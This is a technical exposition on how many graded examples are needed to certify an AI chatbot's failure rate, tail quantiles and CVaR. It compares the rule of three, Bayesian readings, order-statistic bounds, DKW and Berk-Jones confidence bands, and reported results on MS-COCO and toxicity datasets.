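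An evaluator who repeats the test until it shows no failures loses the guarantee. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a 299-answer test, but a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts on fresh answers. The guarantee is also lost if the evaluator keeps drawing answers until 299 in a row pass, because the same chatbot will eventually produce such a run, after about 1,900 answers on average. An evaluator who wants the option of a second attempt has to plan for it, for example by giving each attempt half of δ, which raises the minimum from 299 to 368 answers per attempt.

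The rule of three still applies to a system that revises its own output, as long as users get the same revision process. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tests a program that translates plain descriptions into SysML v2, a modelling language for engineers, and revises each translation until a checker accepts it. Each case counts once, however many revisions it took. All 604 cases ended without errors, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.5%. The paper limits this claim to the mixture of four models it tested.

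A report should give n and the number of failures, not just "0%", because four failures in 1,000 also round to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that without a denominator or a rounding convention, a reader can't tell whether a reported 0% means no failures.

### How often a good system passes

The guarantee protects users against a bad system passing the test. It does not protect a developer whose system is good enough but fails by bad luck, which is common with a zero-failure test. The table shows a test of 299 answers, which certifies a failure rate of at most 1%.

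| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 299 answers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.25% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.035% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

A chatbot whose failure rate is half the target fails the test almost four times in five. For an even chance of passing, it needs a failure rate of about a quarter of the target, and for a 90% chance, about 1/28 of the target.

These factors hardly depend on the size of the test. A chatbot passes with probability a if its failure rate is about ln(1/a)/n, while the test certifies a rate of about ln(1/δ)/n. The ratio is ln(1/δ)/ln(1/a), in which n cancels. At 95% confidence it is 2.996/0.105, or 28, for a 90% chance of passing and 2.996/0.693, or 4.3, for an even chance. At 99% confidence the factors are 44 and 6.6. (The wrong formula in Browne's letter turns out to answer this question. 1 − 0.95^(1/n) is the failure rate at which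 a system passes 95% of the time, 58 times lower than the certified rate.)

Suppose a developer has to show that a chatbot's failure rate is below 1%, using a test that allows no failures in 299 answers. If the true rate is about 0.25%, the chatbot is more likely than not to fail the test. A single failure means the test did not certify the chatbot, but it is not evidence that the chatbot misses the target, since a rate of 0.33% produces one failure in 299 answers on average. The developer then has a reason to test again, but should not do so without having planned for it. A good system is more likely to pass a test that allows a few failures, but such a test needs more examples.

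The minimum number of answers is enough to certify a given rate if none of them fail, but it is a poor choice for a system that is only moderately better than the target. An evaluator who can collect only 299 answers should first estimate the chance of passing from what is known about the system's likely failure rate.

### The Bayesian reading

To get a probability about one particular chatbot, the evaluator needs a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test. The traditional neutral choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally plausible. After a clean test, the plausibility of a rate p is proportional to (1 − p)^n, the chance that a chatbot with that rate would pass. The probability that the rate exceeds x is then (1 − x)^(n+1). Setting this equal to δ gives a limit of 1 − δ^(1/(n+1)), which is the exact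 bound for a test with one more clean example. After 298 clean answers, a Bayesian with this prior is 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1%, while the ordinary test needs 299. Jovanovic and Levy approximate the 95% Bayesian limit as 3/(n + 1).

The average of the same distribution, 1/(n + 2), is the probability that the next answer fails. This is Laplace's *rule of succession* from the eighteenth century, which he illustrated with the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After 299 answers with no failures, it gives an estimate of 0.33%, a third of the 95% upper limit from 3/n.

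The agreement depends on the prior. Tuyl and colleagues find that among the common priors meant to express ignorance, only the uniform prior and one proposed by Zellner match the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, also popular, puts more weight on rates close to 0% and 100%, and for the 167 patients with the new contrast agent it gives a limit of about 1.1% instead of 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that no prior is neutral when there are no events. They also object that a uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the event rate is above 50%, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent, and they recommend priors based on real knowledge.

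The bound can be interpreted as a statement about this test without a prior. Eddings points out in the second letter that at a failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a clean test is exactly one-twentieth as probable as it is for a system that never fails. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which audits safety benchmarks for AI models, uses the same kind of ratio to compare a system with one that fails half as often. A run of 299 clean answers is about 4.5 times as probable at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, and a ratio of ten takes 458 clean answers. How much an evaluator should believe after such a test still depends on what was plausible before it.

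The uniform prior is accurate when an organisation tests many chatbots whose failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. About 95% of the chatbots that give 299 answers without a failure then have a failure rate below 1%. If the rates are instead spread evenly between 0.5% and 2%, about 21% of the chatbots that pass have a rate above 1%, even though each chatbot with a rate above 1% still has less than a 5% chance of passing.

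## How close the bound comes to the true quantile as the calibration set grows

The smallest calibration set that can bound the chatbot's 0.99 quantile has 299 graded answers, and its bound is usually much higher than necessary. For continuous losses, an average of only 0.33% of future answers score above the bound, a third of the 1% allowed. A larger calibration set lowers the bound by an amount that depends on the expected tail count, nε.

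### Plans that allow a few exceedances

With enough examples, the evaluator can allow some losses above the bound, called exceedances. If one is allowed, the bound is the second-highest loss. If the threshold was fixed beforehand, the chatbot passes when at most one answer scores above it. The smallest n that allows r exceedances is the first at which a chatbot with exactly 1% of its answers in the tail has at most a 5% chance of producing r or fewer tail answers among the n examples.

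| Exceedances allowed | Smallest n | Expected tail count | Average share of cases above the bound | Chance of passing if the failure rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2.99 | 0.33% | 22% | 47% |
| 1 | 473 | 4.73 | 0.42% | 32% | 67% |
| 2 | 628 | 6.28 | 0.48% | 39% | 79% |
| 3 | 773 | 7.73 | 0.52% | 46% | 87% |

Allowing the first exceedance requires 174 more examples, the second another 155 and the third another 145. The number added each time falls towards 100, the average number of answers that contain one tail case. *Estimation of a quantile by Wilks’ method*, a page in the documentation of the OpenTURNS software library for uncertainty calculations, lists the same kind of plan for the 0.95 quantile, up to 991 runs. In that list, the first allowed exceedance requires 34 more runs and the thirty-eighth requires 23, and the number added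 can't go below 20.

The extra examples mostly help developers whose systems are good but not excellent. To have a 90% chance of passing a zero-failure test, a chatbot needs a failure rate of about 1/28 of the target. If the test allows three failures in 773 answers, a rate of about 1/4.4 of the target is enough. Both tests protect users equally, because a chatbot that misses the target passes at most 5% of the time.

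The evaluator has to pick the plan before grading starts. Suppose they instead grade 299 answers and, whenever they find more failures than the table allows, extend the test to 473, then 628, then 773. A chatbot that fails just over 1% of the time would pass this test almost 11% of the time, even though each step looks legitimate.

If the chatbot has more failures than the plan allows, the evaluator can still report an upper bound on its failure rate, as long as the threshold and n were fixed in advance. With x failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound is the 95% point of a Beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. Scholz gives an example with 12 failures in 1,600 trials, where the observed rate is 0.75% and the bound is 1.21%. In the running example, three of the 1,000 answers score above 0.8, so the 95% upper bound on the share of all answers scoring above 0.8 is 0.77%.

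### How the excess shrinks

At n = 1,000 and β = 0.99, the bound is X(996), the fifth-highest loss. The next table compares it with the bounds from a smaller and a larger set. In 90% of calibration draws, the share of future cases above the bound falls within the range in the last column.

| n | Expected tail count | Bound on the 0.99 quantile | Average share of cases above it | Range of that share |
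|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | highest loss | 0.33% | 0.02% to 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5th-highest loss | 0.50% | 0.20% to 0.91% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 84th-highest loss | 0.84% | 0.70% to 1.00% |

A perfectly tight bound on the 0.99 quantile would have exactly 1% of cases above it. With 1,000 calibration examples, an average of only 0.5% of cases are above the bound, so it falls at roughly the 0.995 quantile. With 300 examples, the share above the bound can differ by a factor of more than 50 from one calibration draw to another.

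The pattern follows from the spread of the tail count. The number of calibration losses in the true tail has mean nε and a standard deviation of about √(nε). To be 95% sure that the bound is not too low, the evaluator has to count down from the top to about 1.645 standard deviations short of the mean, which is the loss ranked nε − 1.645√(nε). Dividing by n gives the share of cases above the bound:

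ε × (1 − 1.645/√(nε))

The relative excess, the fraction of the permitted tail left unused by the bound, is therefore about 1.645/√(nε). At an expected tail count of 10, the formula gives 52% and the exact value is 50%. At a count of 100, both are 16%. The formula is inaccurate at a count of 3, where it gives 95% and the exact value is 67%. At 99% confidence, 2.326 replaces 1.645.

How close the bound comes to the true quantile depends mainly on the expected tail count, n(1 − β), rather than on n or β separately. With an expected tail count of 10, the bound is the fifth-highest loss whether the evaluator has 100 examples at β = 0.9, 1,000 at β = 0.99, or 10,000 at β = 0.999. Halving the excess takes four times as many examples. Reducing it to 10% takes about 270 expected tail cases, or 27,000 examples at β = 0.99 and 270,000 at β = 0.999.

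In OpenTURNS's results for the 0.95 quantile, the gap in rank between the bound and the plain estimate grows roughly as the square root of the number of runs. The bound ranks five places above the plain estimate at 208 runs and eleven places above it at 991, so 4.8 times as many runs make the gap 2.2 times as large.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes the same step as a change of level, bounding a loss quantile by the empirical quantile at a stricter level. For the chatbot with 1,000 answers, the exact binomial method raises the level from 99% to 99.6%.

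### The excess in units of loss

Developers care about how far the bound is above the true quantile on the loss scale, which depends on the loss distribution as well as the ranks. The table below applies the same three calibration sizes to three loss distributions. The uniform distribution spreads losses evenly between 0 and 1. The exponential distribution has no maximum, but large losses quickly become rare. In the Pareto distribution used here, the share of losses above x is 1/x², so occasional losses are very large. Each entry is the median bound across random draws of the calibration set.

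| Loss distribution | True 0.99 quantile | Bound at n = 300 | Bound at n = 1,000 | Bound at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.998 (+0.8%) | 0.995 (+0.5%) | 0.992 (+0.2%) |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 4.61 | 6.07 (+32%) | 5.37 (+17%) | 4.78 (+4%) |
| Pareto, tail index 2 | 10 | 20.8 (+108%) | 14.6 (+46%) | 10.9 (+9%) |

Suppose half as many cases exceed the bound as the target level allows. For the exponential distribution, the bound is then ln 2, or 0.69, above the true quantile at every tail level, so the relative error shrinks further into the tail. For this Pareto distribution, the bound is √2 times the true quantile at every tail level. An unlucky calibration set also raises the bound more when the tail is heavy. With 300 examples, one calibration set in twenty gives a Pareto bound above 76, more than seven times the true quantile.

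Hallee and Metzroth tested the plans with allowed exceedances on a standard normal distribution, whose 0.99 quantile is 2.326. The limit averaged 23.6% too high with 299 runs, 16.8% with 473, 13.6% with 628, 12.0% with 773 and 10.7% with 913. For their laboratory's reactor code SASQUATCH, where the target is the 0.95 quantile, they recommended 153 runs with three exceedances allowed. The limit from that plan is about 21% too high on average, compared with 41% for the usual 59 runs. These percentages depend on where the scale's zero is. If the simulated temperature averages 1,000 °C with a standard deviation of 50, the limit from 299 runs is about 27 degrees too high, which is only 2.5% of the true quantile.

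How much an error in rank changes the bound depends on the density of losses near the quantile. Moving a few ranks hardly changes the bound where many cases have similar losses, but can change it a lot where cases are sparse. *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation* (2026), a paper on tuning prediction sets, therefore needs the extra assumption that the density stays above some positive constant near the quantile to prove that the calibration quantile is close to the true one. The bound is valid without this assumption, but there is then no general guarantee of how tight it is.

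The bound can be loose even when the loss has a known maximum. Suppose a chatbot's loss is at most 0.3 on 99.5% of its answers and exactly 1 on the other 0.5%, so its 0.99 quantile is at most 0.3. With 300 examples, the bound is the highest loss, which equals 1 in 78% of draws. With 1,000 examples, the bound is the fifth-highest loss, which still equals 1 in 56% of draws. With 10,000, the bound is the 84th-highest loss, which is almost never 1 because the set contains only about 50 answers with that loss. An evaluator with 1,000 answers from each chatbot could therefore report the trivial bound of 1 for this one and a nearly exact bound for one with uniformly distributed losses, using the same method.

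The evaluator can't compute the excess in advance because the true density is unknown, but they can look at the spacing of the top scores. In the running example, the plain estimate X(990) is 0.62 and the bound X(996) is 0.74, so requiring 95% confidence raises the reported value by at most about 0.12 on the harm scale. If the top ten scores had run from 0.63 to 0.68, the increase would have been under 0.06.

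### Bounding every quantile at once

The order-statistic bound is valid for one tail level, which the evaluator picks before seeing the losses. Choosing the level afterwards, or reporting several, requires a *confidence band*, a limit that holds for the whole distribution function F at once. A lower limit on F gives an upper limit on every quantile. Bands are also useful for bounding CVaR, which averages over many quantiles. A band requires more calibration examples than the single-level bound, and how many more depends heavily on which band the evaluator uses.

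The DKW inequality gives the simplest band, with its margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). To bound the β quantile, Snell and colleagues raise β by this margin and take the order statistic at the raised level. If the raised level is more than 1, no order statistic is high enough. The margin therefore has to be no larger than ε, which gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

| Tail level β | Smallest n, single order statistic | Smallest n, DKW |
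|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 150 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 1,497,867 |

Each extra nine in β multiplies the number of examples DKW needs by a hundred, compared with ten for the order-statistic method, because the DKW requirement scales with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε. DKW needs about 1/(2ε) times as many examples, which is 50 times as many at β = 0.99 and 500 times as many at 0.999. The DKW bound is also very loose at its minimum sample size. With 15,000 examples and β = 0.99, DKW gives the highest loss, while the order-statistic method can use the 130th-highest.

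The DKW bound is loose in the tail because it uses the same margin at every quantile. The observed share of losses below a point varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n at the median, or 1.6 percentage points at n = 1,000. At the 0.99 quantile the standard deviation is only 0.3 points. The DKW margin at n = 1,000 is 3.9 points at both quantiles, which is reasonable for the median but far too wide for a 1% tail. Kolmogorov-Smirnov bands use the exact distribution of the largest deviation instead of an inequality, but their margin is also the same at every quantile.

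Berk-Jones bands vary the margin with the rank, because the Beta distribution of the share of cases that X(k) covers is much narrower near the ends than in the middle. The one-sided version that Snell and colleagues use sets a lower bound on this share for each k, so that every X(k) is equally likely to fall short of its bound. That likelihood is chosen so that the probability of at least one shortfall across all ranks is δ.

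Dümbgen and Wellner (2014), in *Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, calculate both kinds of band for n = 500 at 95% confidence. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov margin is 0.0604, so the highest of 500 losses is a bound on the 0.94 quantile. The corresponding Berk-Jones constant is 0.0113, which makes the same loss a bound on the 0.989 quantile. An evaluator who cares about one level only can use it for the 0.994 quantile. (Both bands guard against errors in either direction, so a one-sided band would do slightly better.)

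With that constant, a Berk-Jones band gives a non-trivial bound on the 0.99 quantile from about 565 examples, roughly twice the 299 required for a single order statistic. The correction needed to cover all ranks grows very slowly, because neighbouring order statistics tend to be too low together. Near the ends of the distribution, the band's width is of order (log log n)/n, as *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* (2025) also notes, whereas the DKW width is of order 1/√n everywhere. At β = 0.999, a Berk-Jones band needs roughly 6,000 examples, compared with 1.5 million for DKW.

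*Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (2026) compares the Berk-Jones and DKW bands when an evaluator chooses among models and then reports on the winner. Berk-Jones gives the stronger guarantee for most tail fractions, especially small ones, while DKW is slightly better for intermediate ones. Dümbgen and Wellner designed a band that removes most of Berk-Jones's extra width in the middle and matches it in the tails as n goes to infinity, though they acknowledge that this takes very large samples. For n up to 10,000, the margin of their band at the most extreme ranks is still 1.5 to 2 times that of Berk-Jones, so Berk-Jones is the better choice for extreme quantiles with calibration sets of ordinary size. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) reviews these improvements and notes that a tighter band gives tighter prediction sets when the user picks the coverage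 level after seeing the data.

Dümbgen and Wellner adapt a 1956 proof by Bahadur and Savage to show that no 95% band can place the highest of n losses above the 1 − c/n quantile with probability greater than 0.05 × (1 − c/n)^(−n). For 1,000 examples and the 0.999 quantile (c = 1), this limit is 13.6%, the same as for randomized bounds on a single quantile.

### Guarantees and actual losses on MS-COCO

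In their MS-COCO comparison, Snell and colleagues also measured the actual losses on test images. Their model scores 80 kinds of object in each photograph and reports every kind that scores above a threshold. The loss ranges from 0 to 1 and combines missed objects with falsely reported ones. Each trial used 500 images to calibrate and 1,500 others to test, with β = 0.9, so the expected tail count was 50. For each method, they tried 500 candidate thresholds and chose the one with the lowest guarantee.

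| Method | Guaranteed 0.9 quantile | Actual 0.9 quantile on test images | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order statistics | 0.166 | 0.132 | 26% |
| Berk-Jones | 0.179 | 0.134 | 34% |
| DKW | 0.287 | 0.150 | 91% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.287 | 0.150 | 91% |
| Bound on the mean, converted | 0.968 | 0.154 | 529% |

The last method bounds the mean loss, then applies Markov's inequality, which implies that the 0.9 quantile is at most ten times the mean. The resulting quantile bound is nearly trivial, even though the mean bound is only 0.097. The actual losses also differ between methods because a loose bound leads to a worse threshold, but these differences are small compared with those between the guarantees.

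Dividing δ among the 500 thresholds made every bound looser, since each had to hold with 99.99% confidence. About 50 of the 500 losses lie above the quantile being bounded. At 99.99% confidence, the order-statistic bound is the 27th-highest loss and the DKW bound is the third-highest. For a single threshold at 95% confidence, the order-statistic bound would be the 39th-highest. Snell and colleagues remark that the correction is overly conservative, since neighbouring thresholds produce very similar losses.

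These results are for a tail level less extreme than β = 0.99, where the same experiment would not have worked. With 500 candidates, order statistics need at least 917 examples to bound the 0.99 quantile, and DKW needs 46,052.

### Bates and colleagues' 1,000 to 10,000

Bates and colleagues recommend between 1,000 and 10,000 calibration examples for bounding the average loss, not a quantile. They drew losses between 0 and 1 from Bernoulli and Beta distributions with means of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, at sample sizes from 100 to 10,000, and repeated each setting a million times. They considered a set large enough when the upper bound on the mean came within 10% of the true mean. By this rule of thumb, about 1,000 examples suffice when the target for the average loss is 0.1, a few thousand when it is 0.01, and about 10,000 when it is 0.001. For losses with no maximum, their simulations suggested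 1,000 to 10,000 examples, depending on the distribution.

If most losses are close to the mean, a few thousand are enough to estimate it well, even when the mean is tiny. The guidance is too optimistic for a loss that is 0 on nearly every case and 1 on a few, as with a failure rate. Ten failures in 10,000 answers give an observed rate of 0.1%, but the exact upper bound at 90% confidence, the level used in the main simulations, is 0.154%, more than 50% higher. Getting within 10% would take more than 160 expected failures, which at a 0.1% failure rate means more than 160,000 answers.

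## Calibration sizes for the average loss in the worst cases (CVaR)

The guidance of 1,000 to 10,000 examples is for the average loss over all cases. CVaR averages only the worst fraction ε of cases, and a calibration set of n examples contains about nε of them. An evaluator can bound the 0.99 quantile without knowing how bad the losses beyond it are, but a bound on CVaR has to account for those losses, including ones too rare to have appeared in the sample. Every bound in this section assumes that the loss has a known maximum B, which is 1 on the harm scale.

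### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose all n graded answers score 0, the best possible result. The chatbot's answers could still score B with a small probability p and 0 otherwise. If p is below ε, the worst fraction ε of its answers consists of a share p that score B and a share ε − p that score 0, so its CVaR is pB/ε.

This chatbot produces n clean answers with probability (1 − p)^n. If that probability is above δ, a method that reports less than pB/ε after a clean sample makes false claims too often. The argument works for every p below 1 − δ^(1/n), so after n zeros a valid bound on CVaR must be at least

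B(1 − δ^(1/n)) / ε

At 95% confidence, this floor is roughly 3B/(nε), which is the rule-of-three upper bound on the failure rate, 3/n, multiplied by B and divided by the tail fraction ε. The next table gives its values at this confidence level.

| n | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.10B | 0.99B | trivial |
| 1,000 | 0.03B | 0.30B | trivial |
| 10,000 | 0.003B | 0.03B | 0.30B |
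| 100,000 | 0.0003B | 0.003B | 0.03B |

With 299 examples, the feasibility limit for the quantile at β = 0.99, the floor is essentially B. An evaluator who observes 299 zero losses can claim that the 0.99 quantile is 0 but can say almost nothing about the average loss beyond it. The floor then falls in proportion to 1/n, reaching 0.30B with 1,000 zeros and 0.05B with 5,990. In general, a floor of cB at tail fraction ε requires as many examples as the feasibility limit for a quantile with tail fraction cε. A floor of 0.01B at β = 0.99 therefore requires 29,956 examples, the same number as a bound on the 0.9999 quantile.

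A similar limit applies when the scores are not all zero. As in the proof for the quantile, suppose we set the loss to B on a randomly chosen share p of any chatbot's answers, with p just under 1 − δ^(1/n), so that a sample of n misses all of the changed answers with probability above δ. The CVaR of the altered chatbot is a weighted average, with weight p/ε on B and the rest on the worst of the original answers. Any valid method therefore has to behave as if the maximum loss had a weight of about ln(1/δ)/(nε).

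In the running example, the ten highest of 1,000 scores average 0.76. If the chatbot's true loss distribution matched those 1,000 scores exactly, no method with 95% confidence could always report a bound below 0.86. This figure is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.30 on the maximum possible loss of 1 and 0.70 on the average of the top seven scores, which is 0.80.

### Slow and fast rates

A clean sample is the favourable case. Suppose instead that 0.5% of a chatbot's answers fail and have a loss of 1, while the rest have a loss of 0. Its CVaR at β = 0.99 is 0.5, because half of the worst 1% of answers are failures. When losses take only two values, bounding CVaR is equivalent to bounding the failure rate, so the exact binomial bound applies. The table assumes that the sample contains exactly the expected number of failures.

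| n | Failures | 95% bound on the failure rate | Bound on CVaR | Excess over the true 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.05% | 1 (trivial) | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.63% | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.54% | 0.54 | 0.04 |

With 10,000 examples, the excess is about four times the 0.03 for a clean sample. It also shrinks more slowly, by only a factor of roughly √10 for each tenfold increase in n, because it comes from random variation in the number and severity of the tail losses. The excess falls like 1/(nε) when the tail losses are near zero and like 1/√(nε) when they are large and varied.

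### The published inequalities

Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, adds a margin to the plain estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true CVaR is at most

estimate + B√(5 ln(3/δ) / (nε))

At 95% confidence, the margin is about 4.5B/√(nε). The bound can be non-trivial only if the margin is below B, which requires an expected tail count nε of at least 20.5, or about 2,050 examples at β = 0.99. At this β, the margin is 1.43B with 1,000 examples and 0.45B with 10,000, even if every calibration loss is zero.

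Brown's inequality for the opposite error, an estimate that is too high, has a much larger margin when ε is small. *Deviation inequalities for an estimator of the conditional value-at-risk* (Wang and Gao, 2010) improved that margin to the same 1/√(nε) rate as for estimates that are too low. This helps an evaluator show that a system's CVaR is at least some value, but it does not lower the upper bound on CVaR.

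Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) took a different route in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*. They start from the DKW band, with its margin η = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), and compute the CVaR of the worst distribution that fits inside it. Pariente and Indelman, in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, rewrite the result in a form that is easier to read:

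(η/ε) × B + (1 − η/ε) × (average of the worst fraction ε − η of the calibration losses)

The worst distribution in the band puts a share η of the cases at the maximum loss B. CVaR averages over only the worst fraction ε of cases, so the cases at B have weight η/ε in the average. The bound is trivial when η reaches ε, so at β = 0.99 it requires at least 14,979 examples, as does the DKW bound on the quantile. At n = 15,000 the weight on B is still 0.999, and reducing it to a half takes about 60,000 examples.

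On a clean sample, this bound is lower than Brown's only if the tail fraction is above about 7%. At β = 0.9 and n = 1,000, it is 0.39B, compared with 0.45B for Brown's. At β = 0.99, Brown's margin is smaller, and both are far above the floor.

The margin is wide because of DKW, and a band that narrows in the tail gives a much smaller one. For any band, the weight on B is the share of cases that the band allows above the highest calibration loss, divided by ε. With the Berk-Jones constants from Dümbgen and Wellner's band, that weight at β = 0.99 is about 0.6 with 1,000 examples and 0.06 with 10,000. These weights are twice the floor and shrink at nearly the same rate.

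| Bound on CVaR at β = 0.99 when all losses are zero | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n needed for 0.05B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for any valid method | 0.30B | 0.03B | 5,990 |
| Berk-Jones band | about 0.6B | about 0.06B | about 12,000 |
| Brown's margin | trivial | 0.45B | about 819,000 |
| DKW band | trivial | trivial | about 6 million |

Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, proved an inequality that follows both rates. Apart from constants and logarithms, its margin has one term that grows with √(estimated CVaR/(nε)) and another of order B/(nε). When the observed tail losses are close to zero, only the second term remains. The floor limits how small the constant in that term can be. With 1,000 examples at β = 0.99, the whole term can't be less than 0.30B, whatever the proof technique.

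### CVaR on MS-COCO

In their experiments on photographs, Snell and colleagues also bounded the CVaR at β = 0.9. They used 500 calibration images and 500 candidate thresholds, as they did for the quantile. They turned each confidence band into a bound on every quantile and averaged those bounds over the worst 10%.

They also designed a truncated version of the Berk-Jones band for CVaR. The ordinary band guards against errors at every rank, including the lowest losses, which don't affect CVaR. The truncated band drops the ranks below the tail and uses all of δ on the rest. DKW and single order statistics bound one quantile at a time, so for these methods Snell and colleagues bounded 50 quantiles across the tail and divided δ among them.

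| Method | Guaranteed CVaR | Actual CVaR on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated Berk-Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 |
| Berk-Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Order statistics on a grid | 0.454 | 0.208 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| DKW on a grid | 1.0 | 0.500 |

The best CVaR guarantee is about twice the actual value, while the best guarantee for the 0.9 quantile was only 26% too high. DKW gave all 500 thresholds the trivial guarantee of 1, so it had no basis for choosing among them. Its actual loss was 0.500 in every trial, which is what a model gets on every image if it reports all 80 kinds of object or none of them.

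The Kolmogorov-Smirnov result is close to the weight formula's prediction. At δ = 0.0001 for each of the 500 thresholds, the band's margin is about 0.096. With ε = 0.1, the maximum possible loss gets a weight of 0.96, and the few highest observed losses share the remaining 0.04.

Much of the gap between 0.419 and 0.207 is unavoidable at this sample size and confidence. With 500 examples and δ = 0.0001, the floor requires a weight of at least 0.18 on the maximum loss. For a threshold whose true CVaR is 0.207, no valid method can always guarantee less than about 0.35. For a single threshold chosen in advance, with δ = 0.05, that limit drops to about 0.25. An evaluator with this dataset would gain more from testing fewer thresholds than from using a better band.

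No CVaR guarantee was violated in the 1,000 trials, although δ = 0.05 would have allowed about 50 violations. One reason is the correction for 500 similar thresholds. Another, given by Snell and colleagues, is that a distribution-free bound is tight only for some worst-case distribution, which may not be the one at hand.

The choice of threshold also depends on which guarantee the evaluator wants. Using the ordinary Berk-Jones band on MS-COCO, Snell and colleagues got a guaranteed CVaR of 0.472 when they picked the threshold with the lowest bound on the mean. Picking the threshold with the lowest bound on CVaR reduced this to 0.453 but raised the guaranteed mean from 0.088 to 0.107. On Go Emotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled with emotions, it reduced the guaranteed CVaR much more, from 0.700 to 0.570.

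### The normal approximation

Chen and colleagues average the worst calibration losses and add a multiple of this estimate's standard error (1.645 at 95% confidence), without using the band. For CVaR, the standard error is the standard deviation of the losses divided by ε√n, where losses below the estimated quantile are first raised to that quantile. Weighted sums of the sorted losses, like this estimate, are called L-statistics.

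This method gives lower bounds than a band. Part of the reduction is justified, because a band covers every weighting of the quantiles at once and the evaluator needs only one. The rest comes from ignoring losses that did not appear in the sample. In the running example, the estimate is 0.76 and the standard error is 0.055, so the bound is 0.84, which is below the 0.86 that a valid method must be able to report for a chatbot with this loss distribution.

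The method fails badly when the losses are mostly zero. Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's answers score 1 and the rest score 0, so its CVaR at β = 0.99 is 0.1. About 37% of samples of 1,000 answers contain no failures, which makes the estimate, its standard error and the 95% bound all zero. The bound therefore holds in only about 63% of samples. The theorem behind the method assumes that the loss distribution is continuous and strictly increasing, which rules out this chatbot. However, spreading its scores slightly around 0 and 1 satisfies the assumption and hardly changes the result at n = 1,000. How large n must be for the approximation to be safe depends on the unknown distribution.

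Their experiment did not come close to this problem. They drew 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection made to provoke toxic text, and generated 40 responses to each with LLaMA 2 7B. The toxicity classifier Detoxify stood in for the human raters, and versions of it retrained on biased data served as the cheap automatic scorer. The method filters responses by their automatic score and sets the cut-off so that the CVaR of the "human" score stays below a target between 0.15 and 0.35.

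Chen and colleagues used 60% of the prompts to choose the cut-off and the rest to check it, at β = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With 6,000 calibration prompts, the expected tail count was at least 600. All the methods kept the average CVaR on the held-out prompts under the target, and the L-statistics method came closest to it. Its advantage over the DKW and Berk-Jones bands grew as β increased. They repeated the random split 15 times for the L-statistics and DKW methods, but only three times for Berk-Jones because it was slow to compute, and plotted the averages with error bars. An average below the target does not show that 95% of splits would be below it, and 15 splits are too few to check that.

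### Counting where the future losses will fall

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, looked for a method as tight as L-statistics but valid at finite n. They bound the CVaR of a test set of m future cases rather than that of the whole population.

The n sorted calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins. The first bin runs from the lowest possible loss to X(1), the next from X(1) to X(2), and the last from X(n) to the maximum. The evaluator doesn't know how many of the m test losses will land in each bin, but if all n + m losses are independent draws from one distribution, every set of counts that adds up to m has the same probability, m!n!/(m + n)!.

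The method draws many sets of counts at random, with every possible set equally likely. For each set, it rounds every test loss up to the top edge of its bin and calculates the CVaR of the resulting m losses. The 90% confidence bound is the 90th percentile of these CVaRs.

Each experiment used 200 calibration and 500 test examples and was repeated 1,000 times. The three tasks were outlining polyps in medical images, labelling the objects in MS-COCO photographs and labelling emotions in Reddit comments. The loss was the share of true pixels or labels that the model missed. For each method, the researchers picked the smallest prediction sets whose 90%-confidence bound on the CVaR at β = 0.8 stayed under 0.4. They then recorded how often the test-set CVaR was under 0.4 (the coverage) and its average distance from 0.4. A large distance means the method was too cautious.

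| Task | Distance, truncated Berk-Jones | Distance, occupancy method | Coverage, occupancy method | Coverage, L-statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 0.324 | 0.120 | 93.5% | 84.4% |
| MS-COCO | 0.325 | 0.082 | 95.9% | 84.1% |
| Go Emotions | 0.336 | 0.139 | 92.5% | 84.4% |

The Berk-Jones method had 100% coverage and a typical CVaR of about 0.07, against a limit of 0.4. On MS-COCO it achieved this by listing 6.8 objects per photograph, compared with 3.3 for the occupancy method. Shi and colleagues attribute the occupancy method's coverage above 90% to the loss function, which takes only a few distinct values. On synthetic data with smooth losses, the occupancy method's coverage approached the nominal level as n grew.

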